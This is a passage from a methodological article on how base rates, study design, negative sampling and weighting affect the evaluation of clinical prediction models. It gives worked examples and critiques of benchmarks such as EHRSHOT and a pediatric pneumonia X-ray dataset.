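Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that childbirth is an extreme case, because the signal appears almost at once. They also reanalysed a study that measured lipoprotein(a), a blood protein, in people arriving at hospital with a heart attack. Nobody had measured these patients earlier, so Yuan and colleagues simulated a gradual rise in the protein before the heart attack. Under that assumption, its association with heart attacks at a random earlier time was only 17% to 64% as strong as the published one. Stable features, such as a patient's genes, are largely unaffected by this problem.

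Their main remedy is to count time from a date that staff can know as it happens, such as an admission, a birthday or the first of the month. Alternatively, researchers can draw several windows from each patient's history, or choose the gap before the event at random, provided the windows reach far enough back to cover the whole development of the disease.

### Cohort and case-control designs on the same patients

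*Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (Xie, Puttock and colleagues, 2026) measures how study design affects the prediction of severe flare-ups in adults with mild asthma. Both versions used the same type of neural network and the same predictors. In the cohort version, each of 199,010 patients in southern California had one reference date, and 6.5% had a flare-up in the following year. In the case-control version, each data point was a medical visit for asthma, and 22% of the visits preceded a flare-up within a year.

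| Data for training and testing | Base rate | AUROC | Sensitivity, top 20% flagged | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 6.5% | 0.70 | 44.5% | 81.7% | 14.2% |
| Case-control | 22% | 0.85 | 59.8% | 90.8% | 63.8% |

Adjusting the case-control PPV to a base rate of 6.5% lowers it from 64% to 31%, still more than twice the cohort model's 14%. The rest of the gap comes from the case-control model's higher sensitivity and specificity, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. The case-control model also looked about as well calibrated as the cohort model because the researchers compared its predictions with outcomes in data of the same design, so the case-control results alone would not reveal a problem.

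A model trained on case-control data is not necessarily worse on ordinary patients. Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, compared the two designs for predicting gastrointestinal cancer in younger adults. In their cohorts, 0.12% to 0.17% of patients developed the cancer within two years, whereas cases made up about 9% of the datasets with ten matched controls per case. The case-control models generally scored higher in internal tests, but when all the models were tested on a cohort from a later period, the ranking depended on the algorithm. The best AUPRC for penalised logistic regression came from a cohort design (0.068), while the best for XGBoost (0.086) and for a neural network (0.070) came from a case-control design that counted back from the diagnosis. The uncorrected predictions substantially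 overestimated risk in the later cohort.

In a conference abstract on the same question, Fan reports that the AUPRC of a case-control logistic regression fell from 0.61 in internal testing to 0.01 in later patients. Much of that fall would happen to any model, because the base rate was so much lower in the later patients. But the cohort model scored only 0.17 internally and 0.07 on the later patients, so internal testing ranked the two models in the wrong order.

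Reps, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, replicated published models of dementia and type 2 diabetes in a US claims database to compare case-control and cohort designs. They advise developers who use case-control data to validate the model on a cohort and recalibrate it. They also point out that some designs called "case-control" are cohort designs with undersampled negatives. In a nested case-control study, researchers first define a cohort and then draw the controls from it. If the draw is random and every date is one that staff could have known at the time, the only distortion comes from random undersampling, which is known and correctable. *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research*, a systematic review, likewise accepts nested designs for estimating absolute risks, but considers case-control studies without a parent cohort suitable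 only for finding predictors.

### Natural for one hospital

A test set that keeps every eligible patient has the natural base rate of the place and period it came from. Sepsis, for instance, occurred in 1.8% to 6.4% of encounters at the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Even random parts of one archive can differ. Yèche and colleagues split the Bern patients at random, and intensive care mortality was 8.7% in the training set, 7.1% in validation and 8.3% in test. They would have preferred to train on earlier patients and test on later ones, but the published data contain no admission dates.

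Two health systems can have similar base rates but different patients. Xie and colleagues tested their asthma models at a second health system, in the US Northwest, where 6.7% of patients had a flare-up, compared with 6.5% at the first, in California. But 74% of the northwestern patients had received a quick-relief inhaler in the previous two years, compared with 58% of the Californians, and the northwestern patients were more likely to smoke. The cohort models' AUROC held up at the second site, which is better evidence that the models transfer than the similar base rates are.

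Base rates also change with the season. Suppose 20% of patients with a cough have influenza in January and 2% in July, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both months. Its PPV is 67% in January and 14% in July. A test set that covers the whole year gives a PPV between the two, which is too low for January and too high for July.

What counts as a positive depends on coding practice. Harutyunyan and colleagues used billing codes to label diagnoses in MIMIC-III, and about 14% of stays had septicaemia. Wang and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a definition based on organ failure and suspected infection, and 46.9% of their MIMIC-III sample had sepsis. They oversampled patients who died, which explains some of the difference because those patients are more likely to have had sepsis. But even if every patient who died had it, undoing the sampling would leave a base rate of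 about 35%. Incentives also affect recording, and Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that staff generally document data more carefully when the hospital also needs the data for national quality reporting.

Albu and colleagues note that the choice of laboratory tests depends heavily on the patient's condition and on hospital procedures. A cohort of "patients with a lactate result" therefore consists of patients clinicians were already worried about, and a hospital that tests more freely will have a lower base rate in such a cohort even if its patients have the same illnesses.

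Referral also affects the base rate, as in the ovarian tumour data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues. The data include only women who had surgery, because surgery provides the tissue that shows whether a tumour is malignant. Women whose tumours looked harmless enough to leave alone are missing. The 20% base rate is therefore natural for surgeons choosing between types of operation, but too high for a clinic deciding whom to refer.

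A hypothetical example shows why correcting the base rate is not enough. Of 1,000 women seen at a clinic with an ovarian mass, 50 have cancer. A model flags 40 of the 50 cancers and 95 of the 950 benign masses. Surgeons operate on 250 women: all 50 with cancer, the 95 with benign masses that the model would flag (these also look suspicious to surgeons), and 105 others with benign masses.

| | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
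|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clinic | 5% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Women who had surgery | 20% | 80% | 52.5% | 30% |
| Surgery results adjusted to a 5% base rate | 5% | 80% | 52.5% | 8% |

Selection for surgery removed the easy negatives, so the model's specificity looks much lower in the surgical data than it is in the clinic. The PPV in the surgical data is still correct, because every woman the model flagged had an operation. If an evaluator adjusts it to the clinic's true base rate, the correct PPV of 30% becomes an incorrect 8%.

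## When may a benchmark sample its negatives, and how is the result corrected?

Researchers may discard negatives from a test set if they do so at random and record the fraction they keep. They can then weight the remaining negatives to estimate the scores at the original base rate, although the confidence intervals will be wider. In the ovarian example, surgeons had picked out the suspicious masses, so no single weight would restore the model's specificity in the clinic.

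### What recent benchmarks do

Saving computation is a common reason for sampling. In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) used large language models to turn admission notes from MIMIC-III into 50 questions and answers per patient, then fine-tuned smaller language models to predict death. To reduce the computation needed, they discarded negatives at random until the classes were equal in the training, validation and test sets. The test set has 2,050 admissions, half of which ended in death. If deaths made up 11.5% of the original admissions, as in MIMIC-III as a whole, they kept about one negative in eight.

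K and colleagues report AUROCs, which random sampling of negatives leaves unchanged on average. The best model had an AUROC of 0.889 with the full notes and 0.869 with the questions and answers. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.889 is about ±0.015 with 1,025 negatives, and keeping all 7,900 or so would narrow it only to ±0.013. The design therefore suits their question of how much information the conversion loses, but it doesn't measure PPV or calibration. Their description of the data gives the sizes after sampling but not the number of negatives discarded, so a reader who wants to correct for the sampling needs a base rate from elsewhere.

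Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, had a language model write and revise a short program of rules that predicts an outcome. They tried this on depression in UK Biobank, a large health study, and on a private database of critical care patients. Each test set had 500 positives and 500 negatives. (Their error counts show 1,500 of each because they pooled three runs.)

When the classes are the same size, flagging every patient gives an F1 of 0.667. Among seven language models compared as rule writers, the best mean F1 on the depression task was 0.664. The rules with that score flagged 90% of the positives and 81% of the negatives. Their PPV is 53% on the balanced test set and would be 5.5% at a base rate of 5%, hardly better than picking patients at random.

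Another experiment varied the training ratio, up to 50 negatives per positive, and kept the test set balanced. At the extreme ratio, most of the conventional models flagged almost no patients, while the rules usually still separated the two classes. But the conventional models used a cut-off of 0.5. After training on 50 negatives per positive, a predicted risk of 2% corresponds to a 50% chance of being positive in a balanced test set. Much of the difference may therefore come from the cut-off, but we can't tell how much without AUROCs.

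Some benchmarks balance only the training data. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Thapa et al., 2023) uses the Stanford records of 6,739 patients to measure how well models learn 15 prediction tasks from few examples. It trains each model on *k* positives and *k* negatives, with *k* between 1 and 128, tunes it on another *k* of each, and calculates AUROC and AUPRC on the entire test split. Balanced training inflates the predicted risks, but this doesn't change either score because both depend only on how the risks are ranked.

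The EHRSHOT test split does not have the hospital's base rates. Wornow and colleagues selected the benchmark's 6,739 patients from a database of 3.67 million to suit the tasks. For each rare outcome, they cut the negatives to five per positive, then merged the patients chosen for all the tasks. A patient chosen because of lupus or a heart attack can count as a negative for pancreatic cancer. The negatives are therefore not a random sample of ordinary patients, and a single weight cannot correct for the selection.

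*Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) uses the official EHRSHOT splits for two tasks and also reports F1 at a threshold of 0.5. It gives neither the base rates of its test sets nor the class mix of its few-shot training samples, and both affect F1. In the official split, 260 of 2,189 discharges (11.9%) led to a readmission, so flagging every discharge would give an F1 of 0.21. The four language models in the comparison scored 0.21 to 0.23.

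For pancreatic cancer, a model pretrained on 2.57 million patients' records had an F1 of 0.085 after few-shot training and 0.163 after training on all the data. Its AUROC was about the same (0.703 and 0.706), and its AUPRC was slightly higher after few-shot training (0.117 against 0.103). F1 was probably lower after few-shot training because the few-shot samples were balanced, as in EHRSHOT, which made the predicted risks too high, so a threshold of 0.5 flagged too many patients.

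*LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) samples the EHRSHOT test data further. Several of the methods it evaluates call a language model for every example, so to stay within budget the researchers cut the test sets for laboratory results and chest X-rays to at most 1,000 positives and an equal number of negatives. They left the other tasks' test sets unchanged. The original hypoglycaemia test set has 783 positives among 100,568 results (0.8%), so they kept one negative in 127. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would have a PPV of 89% on the reduced set and 6% on the original. For chest X-rays, 68% of the original reports list a finding, so balancing made positives rarer.

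Researchers can use a language model without sampling negatives. *M2G-LLM* (2026) uses class weights to fine-tune Llama 3-8B, an open-weight language model, and does not resample at evaluation.

### What sampling saves and what it loses

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 patients, 500 of them positive, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The model raises 400 true alarms and 995 false ones, so its PPV is 29%. If each prediction costs 2 cents, testing the model on everyone costs $2,000. Testing it on all 500 positives and 2,000 random negatives costs $50.

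An evaluator with only $50 should include all 500 positives and sample just the negatives. A random sample of 2,500 patients would contain 12 or 13 positives, giving a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 50–95%. Including all 500 positives narrows that interval to 76–83%, and narrows the interval for PPV from 16–45% to 21–40%.

Positives matter more than negatives for sensitivity and, usually, for AUROC. This does not hold for PPV when specificity is high, because PPV then depends on a small number of false alarms.

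| Negatives per positive | Negatives tested | Expected false alarms in the sample | Cost at 2 cents each | 95% range for PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5 | $20 | 15% to 55% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 20 | $50 | 21% to 40% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 100 | $210 | 25% to 33% |
| 199 (all) | 99,500 | 995 | $2,000 | 27% to 30% |

These ranges account only for chance variation in the number of false alarms. With four negatives per positive, the estimate of the false-positive rate is based on about 20 patients, so a hospital could expect anywhere from 1.5 to nearly 4 false alarms for each true one, which is too wide a range for most staffing decisions. With 20 negatives per positive, the range is much closer to the best possible, at about a tenth of the cost.

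The number of negatives to test therefore depends on the expected specificity. To get about 100 false alarms, an evaluator needs 10,000 negatives if specificity is 99%, but only 1,000 if it is 90%, as it is for the cardiac arrest alert.

### Weighting the sampled negatives

Correcting for random sampling takes five steps:

1. Keep every positive.
2. Draw the negatives at random from all eligible negatives in the test set, after splitting the data by patient.
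3. Record the sampling fraction *f*, the number of negatives drawn divided by the number available.
4. Give each positive a weight of 1 and each sampled negative a weight of 1/*f*.
5. Calculate every score with these weights, and give an interval for each.

In the example, *f* is 2,000/99,500, or about 2%, so each sampled negative stands for about 50 patients. If TP and FP are the true and false positives counted in the sample,

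PPV = TP / (TP + FP/*f*)

With 400 true alarms and 20 false ones, this gives 400/(400 + 995), or 29%. Without the weights it would be 400/420, or 95%.

For AUPRC, the evaluator calculates precision in this weighted way at every threshold. For calibration, the same weights go into the observed frequencies, the calibration curve and the regressions that estimate the intercept and slope. Net benefit becomes

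net benefit = [TP − (FP/*f*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)] / (*P* + *N*/*f*)

where *P* and *N* are the numbers of positives and negatives in the sample and *t* is the risk threshold.

| Score | Sample, no weights | Sample, weighted | All 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 95% | 29% (21% to 40%) | 29% (27% to 30%) |
| Observed frequency among patients with a true risk of 1% | 33% | 1% | 1% |
| Net benefit per 10,000, 10% threshold | 1,591 | 29 (23 to 33) | 29 (28 to 30) |
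| Net benefit per 10,000, 25% threshold | 1,573 | 7 (−11 to 20) | 7 (5 to 9) |

The weighted sample is enough to show that the model helps at a 10% threshold, where a false positive counts a ninth as much as a true positive. At a 25% threshold, which is close to the model's PPV, the full data can show whether the model helps or harms, but the weighted sample cannot.

The weights add no information, so software that treats a weight of 50 as 50 separate patients will report confidence intervals that are far too narrow. A bootstrap avoids this by redrawing the sampled patients many times, positives and negatives separately, and repeating the weighted calculation each time. If patients contribute several predictions, the evaluator should redraw patients, not individual predictions.

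If a benchmark includes both fast and slow models, the evaluator can use a fast one to check the sampling and weights. Logistic regression takes almost no compute, so the evaluator can score it on all 100,000 patients and on the weighted sample. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, there is an error in the draw or the weights.

Evaluators can also sample likely false positives more heavily than other negatives, then weight each case to correct for its chance of selection. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020), which concerns finding rare matching pairs, uses this method because scaling up a random sample gives an unbiased count of false positives, but one that varies widely when they are rare.

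In the example, suppose a model that needs little compute selects 5,000 negatives that include 90% of the false alarms. The evaluator tests all of these with a weight of 1, and a random 5,000 of the other 94,500 with a weight of 18.9. The range for PPV is about 26% to 31%, compared with 25% to 33% for 10,000 negatives drawn with equal probability. If the selecting model performs badly, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, because every negative had a known chance of selection.

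Weighting also works when positives are rarer in the test set than in the setting of interest, and it uses more of the data than discarding negatives does. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) tested a network for detecting one kind of lizard, which appeared in 0.1% of the images. The researchers estimated its performance at a base rate of 1% both by discarding negatives until 5,000 images remained and by keeping all the images and adjusting precision by formula. When they repeated the first method 30 times, the precision-recall curves varied considerably. They recommend using the larger dataset and adjusting the scores. RARE25 had the reverse problem, too high a share of positives, and resampled the positives while keeping every negative.

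### Adjusting to another hospital's base rate

Weighting the results back to the dataset's own ratio assumes only that the negatives were drawn at random. Projecting the results to a hospital with a different base rate also requires assuming that positives and negatives each have the same score distribution there as in the test set.

Godau and colleagues make this assumption in their workflow for moving an image classifier to a new setting. It has five steps:

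1. Estimate the base rate in the new setting, for example from medical records or published studies.
2. Recalibrate the model. Each class gets a weight equal to its share in the new setting divided by its share in the calibration data.
3. Evaluate the model with a score that takes the new base rate as an input.
4. Derive the decision threshold from the costs of each mistake and the recalibrated risks, instead of tuning it on the old data.
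5. Check the result on data from the new setting.

If the calibration data are balanced and the new base rate is 1%, the second step weights positives by 0.02 and negatives by 1.98. The recalibration fits a constant as well as the usual scaling factor, because scaling alone cannot correct a shift in the base rate.

Their preferred score is expected cost, the average cost of the model's mistakes per patient. With two classes it is

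expected cost = π × (1 − Se) × *C*ₘ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × *C*ₐ

where *C*ₘ is the cost of a missed positive and *C*ₐ the cost of a false alarm. If a missed cardiac arrest is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the arrest model costs 0.01 × 0.2 × 19 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.137 per patient. Having no alert costs 0.19. These costs correspond to a 5% risk threshold, and expected cost then ranks models in the same order as net benefit at that threshold. If both mistakes cost 1, expected cost is 1 minus accuracy.

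In one study of 30 image tasks, ignoring the change in base rate distorted accuracy and F1, and adjusting for it lowered expected cost by 25% on average.

The first step is often the hardest because a hospital may not know its base rate. The extended study, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), estimates it from unlabelled images, so nobody has to annotate data from the new hospital. It reports accurate and reliable estimates on the 30 tasks.

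Rare outcomes are a harder test. The simplest method of this kind works backwards from the share of patients flagged:

π = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The arrest model flags 10.7% of patients, which gives the correct base rate of 1% if the evaluator knows that specificity is 90%. Assuming 91% would give an estimate of 2.4%, and assuming 89% would give a negative number. At a base rate of 30%, mistaking 90% for 91% would change the estimate only to 31%. More sophisticated estimators have the same problem, because when few patients are positives, a small change in the scores of negatives looks like a large change in the base rate.

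The assumption about scores suits images better than risk factors. A tumour produces much the same shadow on a scan wherever the patient lives, and a hospital with more tumours has more scans with such shadows. But suppose that a complication affects 1% of younger patients and 5% of older ones at every hospital. Three quarters of the patients at hospital A are young, so its base rate is 2%. Three quarters at hospital B are old, so its base rate is 4%. A model that uses age and is calibrated at A is already calibrated at B. Adjusting it to B's base rate would roughly double the odds for everyone and raise older patients' predicted risk from 5% to 9.7%.

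Before adjusting a model, users need to know why the base rate differs. If the patients differ in ways the model already takes into account, its predicted risks need no change. The evaluator should still recalculate PPV, using the new hospital's mix of patients rather than the old sensitivity and specificity.

### The pneumonia benchmark

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a widely used set of children's chest X-rays in which scores within a class change. They trained nine image classifiers and tested them on the official test set, which had 618 images after they removed duplicates. Pneumonia appears in 62.5% of these images, so a classifier that flags every image is 62.5% accurate.

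When they chose each model's threshold on validation data, mean balanced accuracy on the test set was 0.787. They then set the threshold without using labels, by matching the share of test images flagged to an assumed base rate. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.863, close to the 0.870 they got by choosing the threshold on the test labels.

The class ratio alone cannot explain that gain, because neither balanced accuracy nor the method for choosing the first threshold depends on the ratio. The errors were mostly normal images flagged as pneumonia. One of the best networks flagged 99.6% of the pneumonia images but also 37% of the normal ones, which together made up 76% of the test set. Choosing a threshold that makes the share of flagged images match the base rate removes many of these false alarms.

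Vangala and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell training images from test images, which confirmed that the two sets differ. Its AUROC was 0.898 for normal X-rays and 0.664 for those with pneumonia, where 0.5 would mean the sets were indistinguishable. Nothing in the published data explains the difference. Recalibrating on validation data barely reduced expected calibration error, from 0.172 to 0.169, and the error rose in 9 of 26 runs.

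Pooling the training and test images would allow a larger test set with any class ratio, but it would hide this problem. A model given only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training images and 0.496 on the official test set. Two published studies that pooled the images report accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988, which may partly reflect such shortcuts.

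Vangala and colleagues compared eight pretrained networks whose mean AUROCs run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. They report a difference of only 0.026, which does not match these results, and conclude from it that evaluation choices matter more than the choice of network. The 0.081 range is larger than the average effect of fine-tuning the whole network instead of only its last layer (0.044). Their conclusion does hold for thresholds. Replacing the 0.5 threshold with one chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, while the eight networks span only 0.060 on that measure.

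### Too few positives

A small test set that keeps the natural ratio may hold so few positives that chance decides which model ranks first. The EHRSHOT test split has about 2,000 to 2,200 predictions for each of the tasks below. The last column gives the approximate 95% interval for a model with an AUROC of 0.75, counting one prediction per patient.

| Task | Share of predictions that are positive | Patients with a positive | Interval around an AUROC of 0.75 |
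|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of at least 7 days | 25.1% | 412 | ±0.03 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 11.9% | 151 | ±0.05 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 4.2% | 75 | ±0.07 |
| New pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 40 | ±0.09 |
| New coeliac disease | 0.9% | 13 | ±0.15 |

Wornow and colleagues acknowledge that 13 patients are too few for a stable estimate. If one model has a true AUROC of 0.80 for coeliac disease, another has 0.75, and their errors are moderately correlated, the worse model will score higher in about a quarter of test sets this size. With 100 positives and many negatives, that happens about 4% of the time. The noise carries into the EHRSHOT average for new diagnoses, which gives coeliac disease as much weight as hypertension, even though hypertension has 130 positive patients.

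Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 positive patients. At a base rate of 1%, that means about 25,000 patients in total. Making more predictions for the same patients adds little precision.

A benchmark that can't afford predictions for every patient should keep every positive and sample the negatives with known weights. Wang and colleagues tested on 600 patients from each archive. At their mortality rate of 27%, that gives about 162 deaths per archive, compared with about 64 at the 10.6% rate in the other study with the same first author. Their oversampling of deaths would have been sound if they had reported the sampling fractions.

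When positives are scarce, researchers need more years of data or more hospitals. Cross-validation can also help, because it tests on each patient once. EHRSHOT has 69 patients with a new diagnosis of coeliac disease across its three splits, and scoring all of them would narrow the interval from ±0.15 to about ±0.07. But a model pretrained on the training patients would then be tested on patients from its own pretraining data, so this works only for models trained from scratch.

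Researchers can also compare models on the same patients and report an interval for the difference in performance, which is usually narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Vangala and colleagues did this with their networks and found most pairs too close to distinguish on 618 images. A benchmark should report such pairs as tied.

### What to report about the ratio

Vangala and colleagues recommend that seven details accompany any headline score, including the split, the threshold and the uncertainty. They ask for a metric that exposes class imbalance, but not for the ratio itself. To let readers correct a result for sampling, a benchmark's documentation should give:

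- what one case is (a patient, an admission, an hour or an image), and how many patients the cases come from
- the numbers of positives and negatives in the training, validation and test sets, before and after any sampling
- how the researchers drew the sample, whether they did so before or after splitting the data, and the fraction of each class they kept
- the base rate expected where the model will be used, and the source of that figure
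- which scores use weights, with PPV, AUPRC, calibration and net benefit always weighted if the test set is a sample
- the scores that a random ranking and a rule of flagging everyone would get on the same test set
- the threshold, and the base rate of the data on which the researchers chose it
- intervals that reflect the number of patients actually tested
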